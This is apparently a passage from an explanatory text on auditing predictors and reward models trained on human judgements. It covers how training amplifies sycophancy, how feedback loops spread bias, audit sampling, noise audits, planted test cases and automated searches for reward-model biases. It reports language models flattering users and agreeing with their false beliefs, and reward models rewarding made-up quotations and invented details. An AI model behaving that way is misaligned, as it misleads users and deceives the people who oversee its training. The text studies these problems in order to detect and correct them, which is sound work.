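Suppose the language model agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training. The table shows how often it would agree afterwards.

| Strength of training, β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
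| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is 55% in every row, but the model can end up agreeing 93% of the time because training maximises the score and agreement reliably raises it.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without changing the language model. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the chosen answer agrees unless all the candidates are corrections. With 16 candidates, each with an 80% chance of being a correction, that happens about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶), so the chosen answer agrees about 97% of the time.

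Real scores vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for that case. Let q be the share of the original model's answers that agree, M₁ the average of exp(β × r(y)) over those answers, and M₀ the same average over the correcting answers. Then

change in the share that agrees = q(1 − q)(M₁ − M₀) / (qM₁ + (1 − q)M₀).

Agreement increases if and only if M₁ is larger than M₀. If a language model already always corrects a certain mistake, the factor q(1 − q) is zero, so training has no agreement to amplify.

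When β is small, the condition compares the two groups' average scores. When β is large, a few very high scores can decide the result, so stronger training doesn't always make flattery worse. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The average correction scores 0.5, so weak training increases agreement. But at β = 1, M₁ is 2.7 and M₀ is 15.7, so training reduces agreement.

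Training may not amplify a bias toward agreement even if raters choose agreement most of the time. Under weak training, amplification depends on the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that raters choose a particular agreeing answer over a particular correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of the time and the tenth, perhaps a fawning one, wins 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average is slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

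### How common the condition is

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user also offers a wrong guess or objects to a correct answer. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three reward models trained on human choices then scored the answers. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

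They then had a different language model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, when there were more answers to choose from, flattery became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. That language model also flattered users more after it was trained with reinforcement learning.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The instructions to agree and to correct produced different styles of answer, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model that scores encouraging answers highly could appear to favour agreement. In one prompt that the paper reproduces, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't really an error.

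In Bharadwaj and colleagues' altered pairs, people preferred the sycophantic answer only about half the time. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues, because raters can favour agreement on some questions and correction on others, and training would then push behaviour in opposite directions on the two kinds of question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters would. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but it is worth testing, since a company that collects ratings from its chatbot's users gets that kind of data.

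In the best-known public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). According to Shapira and colleagues, the flattery reportedly resulted from giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. This explanation fits the theory, but outsiders cannot check it without OpenAI's preference data and reward models.

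### Correcting for flattery

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The change subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer, equal to ln(M₁ / M₀) / β when M₁ is larger than M₀ and zero otherwise. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty is 0.20 points, which cancels the raters' preference. The trained model then agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training.

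They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced flattery when developers kept the highest-scoring of several answers. The penalty is difficult to apply because it is meant only for prompts in which the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to recognise false beliefs as well as detect agreement. Training can also exploit any mistakes the detector makes.

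Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied their method to flattery. They chose questions that each reward model judged correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single "agreement" direction from the models' calculations could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. Unlike length, which can vary without making an answer wrong, agreement is an error only when the user is wrong.

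They also found that each reward model favoured the writing styles of some language models and penalised those of others. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. They expect this bias, too, to be hard to remove with a simple correction, because style is mixed with content in ways that vary from prompt to prompt.

Another possible remedy is to replace human raters with feedback from written rules or other models, which would avoid inheriting the raters' biases. Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for this. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial language models to judge the same altered pairs, the models preferred the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People preferred it about half the time, and the reward models trained on people's choices preferred it slightly less often than people did.

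### When advice returns as data

A predictor that advises a reviewer also helps to produce its own future training data. Suppose the software company shows its reviewer a recommendation with each request: approve if the predicted approval is above 80%, otherwise refuse. In the earlier example, the reviewer approves 90% of employees' requests and 70% of contractors', so the tool recommends approving every employee and refusing every contractor. If the reviewer simply follows the recommendation for a share f of requests and decides the rest as before, then

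new approval rate = (1 − f) × reviewer's own rate + f × recommended rate.

The recommended rate is 100% for employees and 0% for contractors. The table assumes equal numbers of each.

| How often the reviewer follows the tool | Employees approved | Contractors approved | Decisions that match the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Half the time | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 100% |

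If the reviewer follows the tool half the time, the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 60. The tool's recommendations also now match 80% of decisions instead of 60%, so a manager who checks it against recent decisions would conclude that it has become more reliable, although its recommendations are the same as before. If the company retrains the tool on these decisions, its scores become 95% and 35%, and a developer who sees only the new record would attribute the whole 60-point gap to the reviewer's own judgment.

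The last row also applies to a predictor that decides alone, if the company stores its decisions as if a person had made them. In hiring, selective labels would then hide the predictor's mistakes, because applicants it ranks low never get an interview.

If the reviewer copies some recommendations but their own judgement stays the same, the gap stops growing after the first round. The retrained tool still recommends refusing contractors, and the reviewer still approves 70% of the contractors they judge independently. The gap can keep growing if the advice changes the reviewer's own judgement. If each round moved the reviewer's own approval rate for contractors a tenth of the way towards the tool's 0%, a reviewer judging without the tool would approve 41% of contractors after five rounds and 24% after ten.

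In experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that interacting with biased AI systems made people more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and to people perceiving AI systems differently from other people. The experiments involved perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so the effect on someone who reviews access requests or job applications could be larger or smaller.

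Flattering chatbots may start a similar loop among the people who rate them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 *Science* paper in which Cheng and colleagues reported that flattering AI increased users' trust in it, preference for it and dependence on it. If users accustomed to flattery supply the next round of ratings, the reward model could learn a stronger preference for agreement. If raters chose agreeing answers 60% of the time instead of 55%, the lead of those answers in the reward model's scores would double, from 0.20 to 0.41 points.

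A company can weaken the loop by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of requests and retraining the predictor only on those decisions. It should also store which recommendation the reviewer saw, if any, so that a developer can later separate the decisions made with a recommendation from those made without one. If the reviewer still approves 70% of contractors when deciding alone, 500 such decisions would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. Recording the reviewer's own decision before revealing the recommendation would give an independent decision on every request, but it saves the reviewer less time.

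Neither method undoes a change in the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer who has learned from the tool to distrust contractors will refuse more of them even when the recommendation is hidden. To detect this change, the company needs the reviewer's decisions from before it introduced the tool, and it should keep them separate from later ones.

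## Auditing a predictor against fresh, careful judgements

Developers usually test a predictor on held-out decisions, which are past decisions kept out of training. This test measures how well the predictor imitates the reviewer on new items. It can't measure how often the reviewer was wrong, because it treats the reviewer's decisions as the correct answers. A predictor that copied every decision would score 100% and repeat all of the reviewer's mistakes.

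Let d be the share of items on which the predictor disagrees with the recorded decision D, and let e be the share on which D disagrees with the target preference P. The predictor's error rate against P then lies between |d − e| and d + e. Suppose the predictor matches 95% of held-out decisions, so d is 5%, and the reviewer was wrong on 8% of items. The predictor is wrong on 3% of items if all its disagreements with D correct the reviewer's mistakes, and on 13% if they are all new mistakes. A better held-out score narrows the range around e, but e can't be calculated from the recorded decisions alone.

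Held-out accuracy can also rank a worse predictor above a better one. In the earlier example of a distrusted department, all 100 requests deserved approval and the reviewer refused 60. A predictor that refuses every request matches 60 of the reviewer's decisions, while one that approves every request matches only 40, so a developer who chooses the higher score gets the predictor that is always wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) formalizes this problem with a biased manager who randomly marks down good candidates from one group.

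A low held-out score is still a useful sign that a model has memorised its training data or failed to learn the reviewer's habits. But to measure the errors a model has inherited from the reviewer, someone has to judge items again under better conditions than the reviewer originally had.

### How to run the audit

1. Write down the target preference. The example below uses the reviewer's considered judgement. A company that cares more about its written rule would need to give different instructions.
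2. Freeze the predictor. Draw one random sample from the items it approves and another from the items it rejects, using only items that played no part in building it.
3. Remove the earlier decision, the prediction and the score from each item, and shuffle the two samples together.
4. Ask the reviewer to judge each item when rested, without a deadline, and with more information than the original form gave.
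5. Lock the new judgements before anyone compares them with the predictions.
6. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the number of items that the sample represents.

Developers can easily break the second step by accident. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) adjusted an automatic labelling program to agree with human labels, then measured its agreement on the same rows. The paper acknowledges that the result was optimistic. In a later blind sample of 120 responses, the program matched the human label 104 times.

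The sample must be random, because otherwise a few hundred checked decisions establish almost nothing about overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what such checks establish without random sampling. Suppose a predictor makes 10,000 decisions, and a careful review of 500 upholds 438. If nobody knows how the company chose the 500, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 4.4% to 99.4%. Many companies check only decisions that drew a complaint or had a score near the threshold. They miss errors the predictor makes with high confidence, which are the kind produced by a bias the reviewer applied every time.

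*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) is a good example to follow for the third and fifth steps. Two annotators independently labelled the same 207 pairs of records and queries with the existing labels removed, and the researchers locked both sets of answers before comparing them. The paper cautions that agreement with the existing labels would not show that those labels were right.

The fourth step often takes the most work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A rested reviewer who rereads such a prompt still has to guess, so the auditor should add the missing information, such as a list of the files the command would change. At five minutes each, 500 items take about 42 hours, so the company should spread them over several weeks to avoid tiring the reviewer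 again.

### Twelve approvals and fifty rejections

Suppose the software company's predictor handles 10,000 requests, approving 9,500 and rejecting 500. The company samples 300 of the approvals and 200 of the rejections. Careful review overturns 12 of the sampled approvals (4%) and 50 of the sampled rejections (25%). That implies 0.04 × 9,500 = 380 wrong approvals and 0.25 × 500 = 125 wrong rejections overall.

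| | Deserve approval | Deserve rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor approves | 9,120 | 380 | 9,500 |
| Predictor rejects | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Total | 9,245 | 755 | 10,000 |

The predictor is right on 9,495 requests, or about 95%, but a rule that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The predictor approves 380 of the 755 requests that deserve rejection, or about half.

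The last step of the audit weights each sample by the size of its group, because rejections make up 40% of the sampled decisions but only 5% of the requests. Without this weighting, the 62 overturned decisions out of 500 would give an error rate of 12.4%, more than double the real figure.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show why the word needs a better definition. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only 33% of the toxic comments. They recommend instead reporting precision (the share of removed comments that were toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that were removed).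 For rejections, the software company's predictor has a precision of 75% and a recall of 50%.

If the reviewer had already decided the sampled requests, the audit can also separate errors the model learned from the reviewer from errors of its own. Suppose the reviewer had originally approved 9 of the 12 overturned approvals and rejected the other 3. Then about 285 of the 380 wrong approvals repeat the reviewer's mistakes, and about 95 are the model's own. The company would look for the cause of the repeated mistakes in the decision record and the cause of the others in the model's training.

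### How sample size changes the answer

The sample of 300 approvals contained only 12 mistakes, and another sample of the same size might easily have contained 8 or 17. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of 2.3% to 6.9% for the rate of wrong approvals. The table shows the interval for smaller and larger samples with the same 4% rate. The last column treats the estimate of 375 correct rejections as exact, which makes little difference.

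| Approvals reviewed | Overturned | Wrong approvals among 9,500 | Share of bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 149 to 935 | 28% to 71% |
| 300 | 12 | 219 to 652 | 37% to 63% |
| 1,200 | 48 | 288 to 500 | 43% to 57% |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. To estimate the 4% to within a fifth of its value (3.2% to 4.8%), the company would have to review about 1,850 of the 9,500 approvals.

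The estimate of overall accuracy is much more precise. Choi and colleagues use the standard formula for its variance, which adds up a term for each group:

(group's share of all items)² × (1 − n / N) × S² / n.

Here N is the number of items in the group, n is the number reviewed, and S² is the variance of correctness within the group, which is close to p(1 − p) for an error rate of p. In the example, accuracy is 95%, with a margin of 2.1 points either way. The share of bad requests that get through could still be 40% or 60%, so a manager who saw only the accuracy figure might wrongly think the audit had settled the matter.

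For wrong rejections, the interval is 20% to 31%, or 98 to 157 requests. If the company had drawn 500 requests at random from all 10,000, it would have reviewed only about 25 rejections. If six of those had been overturned, the interval would have been 12% to 43%. The margin on overall accuracy would have shrunk only from 2.1 to 1.8 points, so reviewing extra rejections makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise.

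Sampling every group equally can waste checks when the only goal is to estimate accuracy. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. When 200 answers were checked, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 points if every group got the same number of checks and 2.46 points if larger groups got proportionally more.

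An auditor can also divide the approvals by predicted score and review more of those in the score ranges where mistakes turn out to be common. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, the best version of this method cut labelling by up to half. A poor predictor can make the method less efficient but can't bias the result, since a person still judges every sampled item. The method is poorly suited to finding an inherited blind spot, because the predictor gives the faulty items the same high scores as the sound ones.

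Companies may be tempted to have a language model do the careful review. Suppose a model accepts 99% of the requests that deserve approval and 60% of those that don't. It agrees with careful human review on 94.5% of the 10,000 requests, which sounds excellent. But it accepts 96.1% of them, so a company that trusted it would think that 3.9% of requests deserved rejection, about half the true 7.6%. The correction is

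share that deserves approval = (q − α) / (s − α),

where q is the share that the model accepts, s is its acceptance rate for good requests and α its acceptance rate for bad ones. The company needs human judgements to estimate s and α, and when the two are close together, small errors in them lead to large errors in the result.

Choi and colleagues tested whether this approach saves human work. Even under favourable assumptions, calibrating the judging model took fewer human labels than a direct audit in only 6 of 56 model pairings on one set of exam questions, and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

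### Showing the same item twice

Careful auditors make mistakes too, and when the predictor's real errors are this rare, even a few mistakes by the auditors can outnumber them. If the auditors wrongly overturn one sound approval in 100, about 3 of the 12 overturned approvals are their own errors, and the estimate of 380 wrong approvals should be closer to 290. If they wrongly overturn 4 in 100, the predictor's approvals might all be correct.

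The auditor measures that inconsistency with hidden repeats, showing the reviewer some items a second time without saying so and counting how many decisions stay the same. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation in messages to teenagers, annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two experienced researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as "annoying", "legitimate" or "unsure", without knowing which papers the uses came from. Each also labelled 80 of the uses a second time under new identifiers. One gave the same label to 61 of the 80 and the other to 67. Many of the changes were between "legitimate"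 and "unsure", and few involved "annoying". Eighty repeats are too few to show that the second researcher was really more consistent, since the 95% intervals are 66% to 84% and 74% to 90%.

The two researchers agreed with themselves far more than with each other about what was annoying. One was annoyed by 91 uses and the other by 66, but only 19 annoyed both. A predictor trained on their pooled labels would be fitted to two different, fairly stable tastes, and more labels from either researcher would not reduce their disagreement.

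A repeat rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate guessing would produce. *PriorProof* (2026) asked raters to compare mathematical proofs, showed each of 12 pairs three times, and counted how many of the 36 choices matched the rater's own majority choice for that pair. The lowest possible score is 24, and a rater who guessed would average 27, or 75%. The researchers also flagged one rater who spent about seven seconds on material designed to take 90 to 120 seconds to read.

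A reviewer who approved 95% of requests at random would still repeat 90.5% of their decisions when shown the same requests again (0.95² + 0.05²), so a high repeat rate can come from guessing. An auditor should therefore have the reviewer judge about as many rejected requests as approved ones again, and report the repeat rate for each group separately.

Repeated items can also vary one thing at a time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests repeating some items unchanged, rewording others, and reversing the order of the answers in some pairs. A rater who prefers a different answer when the order changes is probably not reading carefully, while one who does so when only the wording changes may be forming the preference on the spot.

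In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the top-scoring section stayed the same for 74% of the papers. A language model scored the sections more consistently than the annotators did, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make the model's scores more accurate.

### Noise audits

A company with several reviewers can run a noise audit by giving them all the same case. "Noise" here means unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) made the method widely known. According to Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise*, Kahneman and other colleagues had introduced it in a 2016 magazine article. That article, *Noise* by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, opens with a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices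 of a financial firm. The offices followed the same guidelines but quoted very different prices, and the customer went to a competitor.

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same realistic cases independently, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that when two underwriters at an insurance company priced the same case, the median difference was 55% of their average price, as with quotes of $8,000 and $14,000. For claims adjusters, it was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much difference they would expect, the typical answer was 10%.

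For approvals and rejections, the auditor can count the pairs of reviewers who disagree. If seven of ten reviewers approve a request, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree about it. Whether the predictor counts as wrong on such a request depends largely on which reviewer did the audit. It makes sense to report these requests separately from those where the predictor disagrees with nearly all careful reviewers.

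A noise audit needs no correct answers, so it is easier to run, but it cannot detect a bias that every reviewer shares. Collins, in a blog post on Kahneman's work, illustrates bias with a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy. Ten such scales would agree perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Likewise, if every reviewer refuses contractors from a certain agency, the noise audit will show no problem with those decisions.

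### Planting cases with known answers

To find out what reviewers miss, an auditor can plant items whose correct answer is already known. The simplest are catch items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were, and included some pairs that were identical. Catch items show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but not whether they would spot a subtle fault.

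Airports have the most experience with harder cases. Many use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. It gives screeners regular practice with items that rarely appear in real luggage, shows them each time whether they were right, and measures their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they find too few of the projected items.

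*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. The researchers then had 51 of the screeners rate 600 of the images. They judged that 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat projected onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

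Undercover tests have given much worse results. United States airport screening failed to stop undercover inspectors with weapons or explosives 95% of the time, according to an ABC News report cited by Good Morning America. This isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because the country and the method were different, and inspectors may carry items on their bodies, where a baggage X-ray wouldn't show them. Still, it is a good reason not to treat success on one kind of planted case as proof of general vigilance. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, says on its page *Covert Testing* that testers devise harder tests once officers begin to discover the old ones consistently.

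The same method works on approval predictors and is faster there, since a predictor can judge thousands of planted requests in minutes. The software company could take real requests, add a fault such as a script that copies customer records, and count how many the predictor and the careful reviewers each approve. The faults need to vary in difficulty, because a reviewer who catches 100 planted requests to delete the whole database may still miss the script. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that easy decisions dominate the error rates of people who label posts, so those rates reveal little about the labelers' biases.

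Planted cases also let researchers compare ways of asking. In the permission experiment described earlier, the researchers could compare approval rates between systems because they balanced the same seven overreaching actions, shown in two orders, across all of them. A log of ordinary use would mix the effect of each system with differences in what the agent attempted.

### When careful reviewers share the blind spot

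The most serious objection to this procedure is that a careful reviewer may repeat the original mistake. Suppose the 9,500 approvals include another 100 bad requests with a fault that nobody at the company would recognise, however long they looked. The reviewers again approve any of these that appear in the sample, so the audit still estimates about 380 wrong approvals when the true number is 480. Reviewing more requests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Time, rest and fuller information help with mistakes caused by haste, fatigue or omissions from the form, but they don't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the fault exists or believes it is harmless.

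The company can bring in outside reviewers, who don't share its habits. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration decided that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated officers' performance. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that the agency then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

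Outsiders can also bring different preferences. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, both main annotators had co-written the paper and expected recent uses of the phrase to annoy them more. They labelled the uses without knowing their source, so they couldn't favour this expectation item by item, but it may have made them more alert to the phrase in general. A third author labelled 51 of the items and found 12 of 16 uses from 2019 annoying. Out of 248, one main annotator had found 4 annoying and the other none. The third author had a much lower threshold for annoyance, so it would be odd to say the other two had overlooked something. When an outsider overturns an approval, the company should therefore ask for the reason and show it to the original reviewer. If the reviewer accepts the reason, the outsider has found a blind spot. If the reviewer understands it and still disagrees, the two may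 have different preferences.

Comparing a predictor with fresh, careful judgements won't always show whether it is biased. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) notes that many tasks, such as radiology and spotting misinformation, often have no single agreed standard to check labels against.

Outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If customer records leak after an approval that every careful reviewer upheld, the reviewers missed something. Selective labels are less of a problem here than usual, because missed faults do their damage after approvals, and the company can observe what happens then. To check rejections the same way, the company would have to approve a random few of them. That is reasonable when the request is to read a test database, but it would be reckless if the request were to copy customer records.

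Serious outcomes are hard to check because they are rare and may take months to appear. If the company follows up 300 approvals and finds no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 95 of the 9,500. A script written to copy records secretly may also leave no trace, so the follow-up could miss the leak.

Planted cases can show how large a shared blind spot is if the company knows what kind of fault to look for. Suppose the careful reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted faults. If real faults are about as hard to spot, the reviewers found only about 70% of the wrong approvals in the sample, and the estimated number of wrong approvals rises from 380 to 380 / 0.7, or about 543. If the count of correct rejections stays at 375, the share of bad requests that get through rises from 50% to 59%. This correction applies only to faults like the planted ones.

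## Finding biases nobody thought to look for

Planted faults help only if the company already knows what kind of fault to plant. To find a bias that nobody suspects, an auditor can alter items and see whether the predictor's scores change, search for the features that explain the scores, or compare the outcomes of similar items decided by different reviewers.

### Changing one feature at a time

An altered pair is two versions of the same item that differ in one feature. If the predictor scores the two versions differently, it responds to that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used altered pairs to test jargon and flattery, features they had chosen in advance.

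Suppose the software company's predictor has no field for contractor status. An auditor takes 200 old requests sent from outside email addresses, replaces each address with a company one, and scores the requests again. The average score rises from 71% to 89%, so the predictor relies on the address. The auditor then restores the addresses and changes "contractor" to "employee" wherever it appears. The scores stay the same because the predictor doesn't use that word. An auditor who ran only this second test would conclude that contractors get equal treatment, although their average score is still 16.2 points below that of employees. The second test doesn't detect this gap because it leaves proxies for contractor status, such as the email address, unchanged.

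In practice, it is hard to change only one thing. If an auditor changes an employee to a contractor, the request now needs a confidentiality agreement. Without the agreement, the request breaks the company's rule and a lower score may be correct, but adding it means changing a second thing. Some edits also produce items that would never occur in real use, and a predictor may score those badly just because they are odd. The order of answers, which Fein and colleagues found can bias reward models, is easier to isolate because an auditor can change it without rewriting anything.

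### An automated search

Altered pairs test only the features somebody proposes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose them.

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, such as requests for the assistant's opinion of politicians, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes features that high-scoring answers tend to have. Its instructions don't mention bias, so that it won't simply list the biases it has read about.
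3. A language model rewrites the answers with and without each feature. The researchers measure how much the reward model's score changes and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature.
4. The search keeps the features that most raise the score and least please the judge, asks for variations on them, and tests those too.
5. The researchers retest the survivors on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies, and discard any feature that people would not mind.

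If r is the reward model's score, the strength of its preference for a feature is

average of (r(version with the feature) − r(version without it)).

Wang and colleagues call the preference a bias if this average is above zero and the judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time.

The search on Skywork-V2-8B, which then topped a leading test for reward models, produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. Ten held up for both the reward model and the judge on prompts the search had not used. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo by chance, which led the search to try spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two but scored answers with triple spaces about 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 60% that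 people would prefer them.

More worryingly, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a made-up quotation from an official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested invented details in general. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the versions with them only 16% of the time.

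Preferences also varied with the topic. Across a broad mixture of prompts, formatting an answer as a list changed its score by only 0.02 points, but for how-to questions it added 2.30. An audit that averages over all kinds of request can miss a strong preference that applies to one of them.

The rewriting models may change more than the researchers ask. Wang and colleagues requested minimal edits, avoided features that would need major ones, and looked for effects that held across different rewriters, but they accept that they cannot guarantee the versions differ only in the intended feature. The choice of judge matters more for an audit that compares a reward model with people's preferences. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial language models preferred flattering answers far more often than people did. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, it will prefer the biased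 version more than half the time, and the search will not report the bias.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a smaller search that used 50 pairs of answers to identify six likely biases, then checked them with altered versions of the answers. Retraining three reward models on data built from those biases improved their results on two bias tests and mostly preserved their general ability. This is some evidence that such searches find features worth correcting.

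### Two features that nobody had named

Photographs are harder to search than text because a feature such as the shape of a face has no obvious place in a list of words. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a way to find such features using judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. By law, the judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again.

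The researchers trained a model to predict from a defendant's mug shot alone whether the judge would jail that person. Given one jailed and one released defendant, it picked the jailed one 62.5% of the time. Judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the researchers could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail and the quarter with the lowest, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied did not explain the model's success.

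To find out what the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan reversed the altered-pairs method by changing the prediction and asking people to name the feature that differed.

1. A program takes a synthetic face and alters it to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, changing as little else as possible.
2. Online participants look at pairs of these faces and guess which has the higher prediction. They learn after each guess whether they were right, and earn more for correct guesses.
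3. The participants describe the difference in their own words.
4. A separate group rates real mug shots for the feature that the participants named, and the researchers check whether the ratings track the model's predictions and the judges' decisions.
5. The program makes new pairs that don't differ in that feature, and the process starts again.

Participants began only slightly better than chance and reached almost 70% accuracy. Many of them independently named the same feature, which makes it less likely that they were reading patterns into noise. The first feature was how well groomed the defendant looked, and the second was how heavy or round the face was. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. People who worked in a public defender's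 office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

The researchers do not claim that these features cause judges' decisions. Judges could be responding to something else they notice in court that goes along with a dishevelled appearance, although substance abuse, mental health and poverty did not seem to explain the results. In a laboratory experiment, people who played the judge also jailed defendants more often when the researchers had randomly altered the photograph to make the defendant look less groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that the features affect ordinary people's decisions, but judges may decide differently.

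The procedure can find only features that the record contains and that people can put into words. The software company's record has no photographs, but it has the text of each request, and the same steps would work on that.

### What a set of choices contains

An auditor can also search the decision record before anyone trains a predictor on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven collections of pairwise choices. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features, typically 4 out of a possible 32. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated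 each feature's effect on people's choices with

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is how much more of the feature the first answer has, ℓ is how many more words it has, and σ converts the total into a probability. A positive β means that people tended to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length.

These features, a short list of phrases, captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict about the choices. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, the strongest pattern was a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many refusals were correct responses to requests for harmful content. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 choices in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared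 with 25% for guessing.

Preferences also differed between collections. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in a collection produced by paid annotators. A developer who pools such records trains the predictor on preferences that partly cancel each other out.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences people expressed from those a dataset could have measured. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, people's choices cannot show whether they prefer secular answers to religious ones. Similarly, the company's reviewer has never seen a payroll request, so the reviewer's past decisions cannot show how they would judge one.

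The features are correlations, and their short descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. The method also isn't suited to questions with a right answer, because the lists of numbers probably don't record whether an answer is correct. The researchers therefore removed mathematics and coding questions.

### How much a search misses

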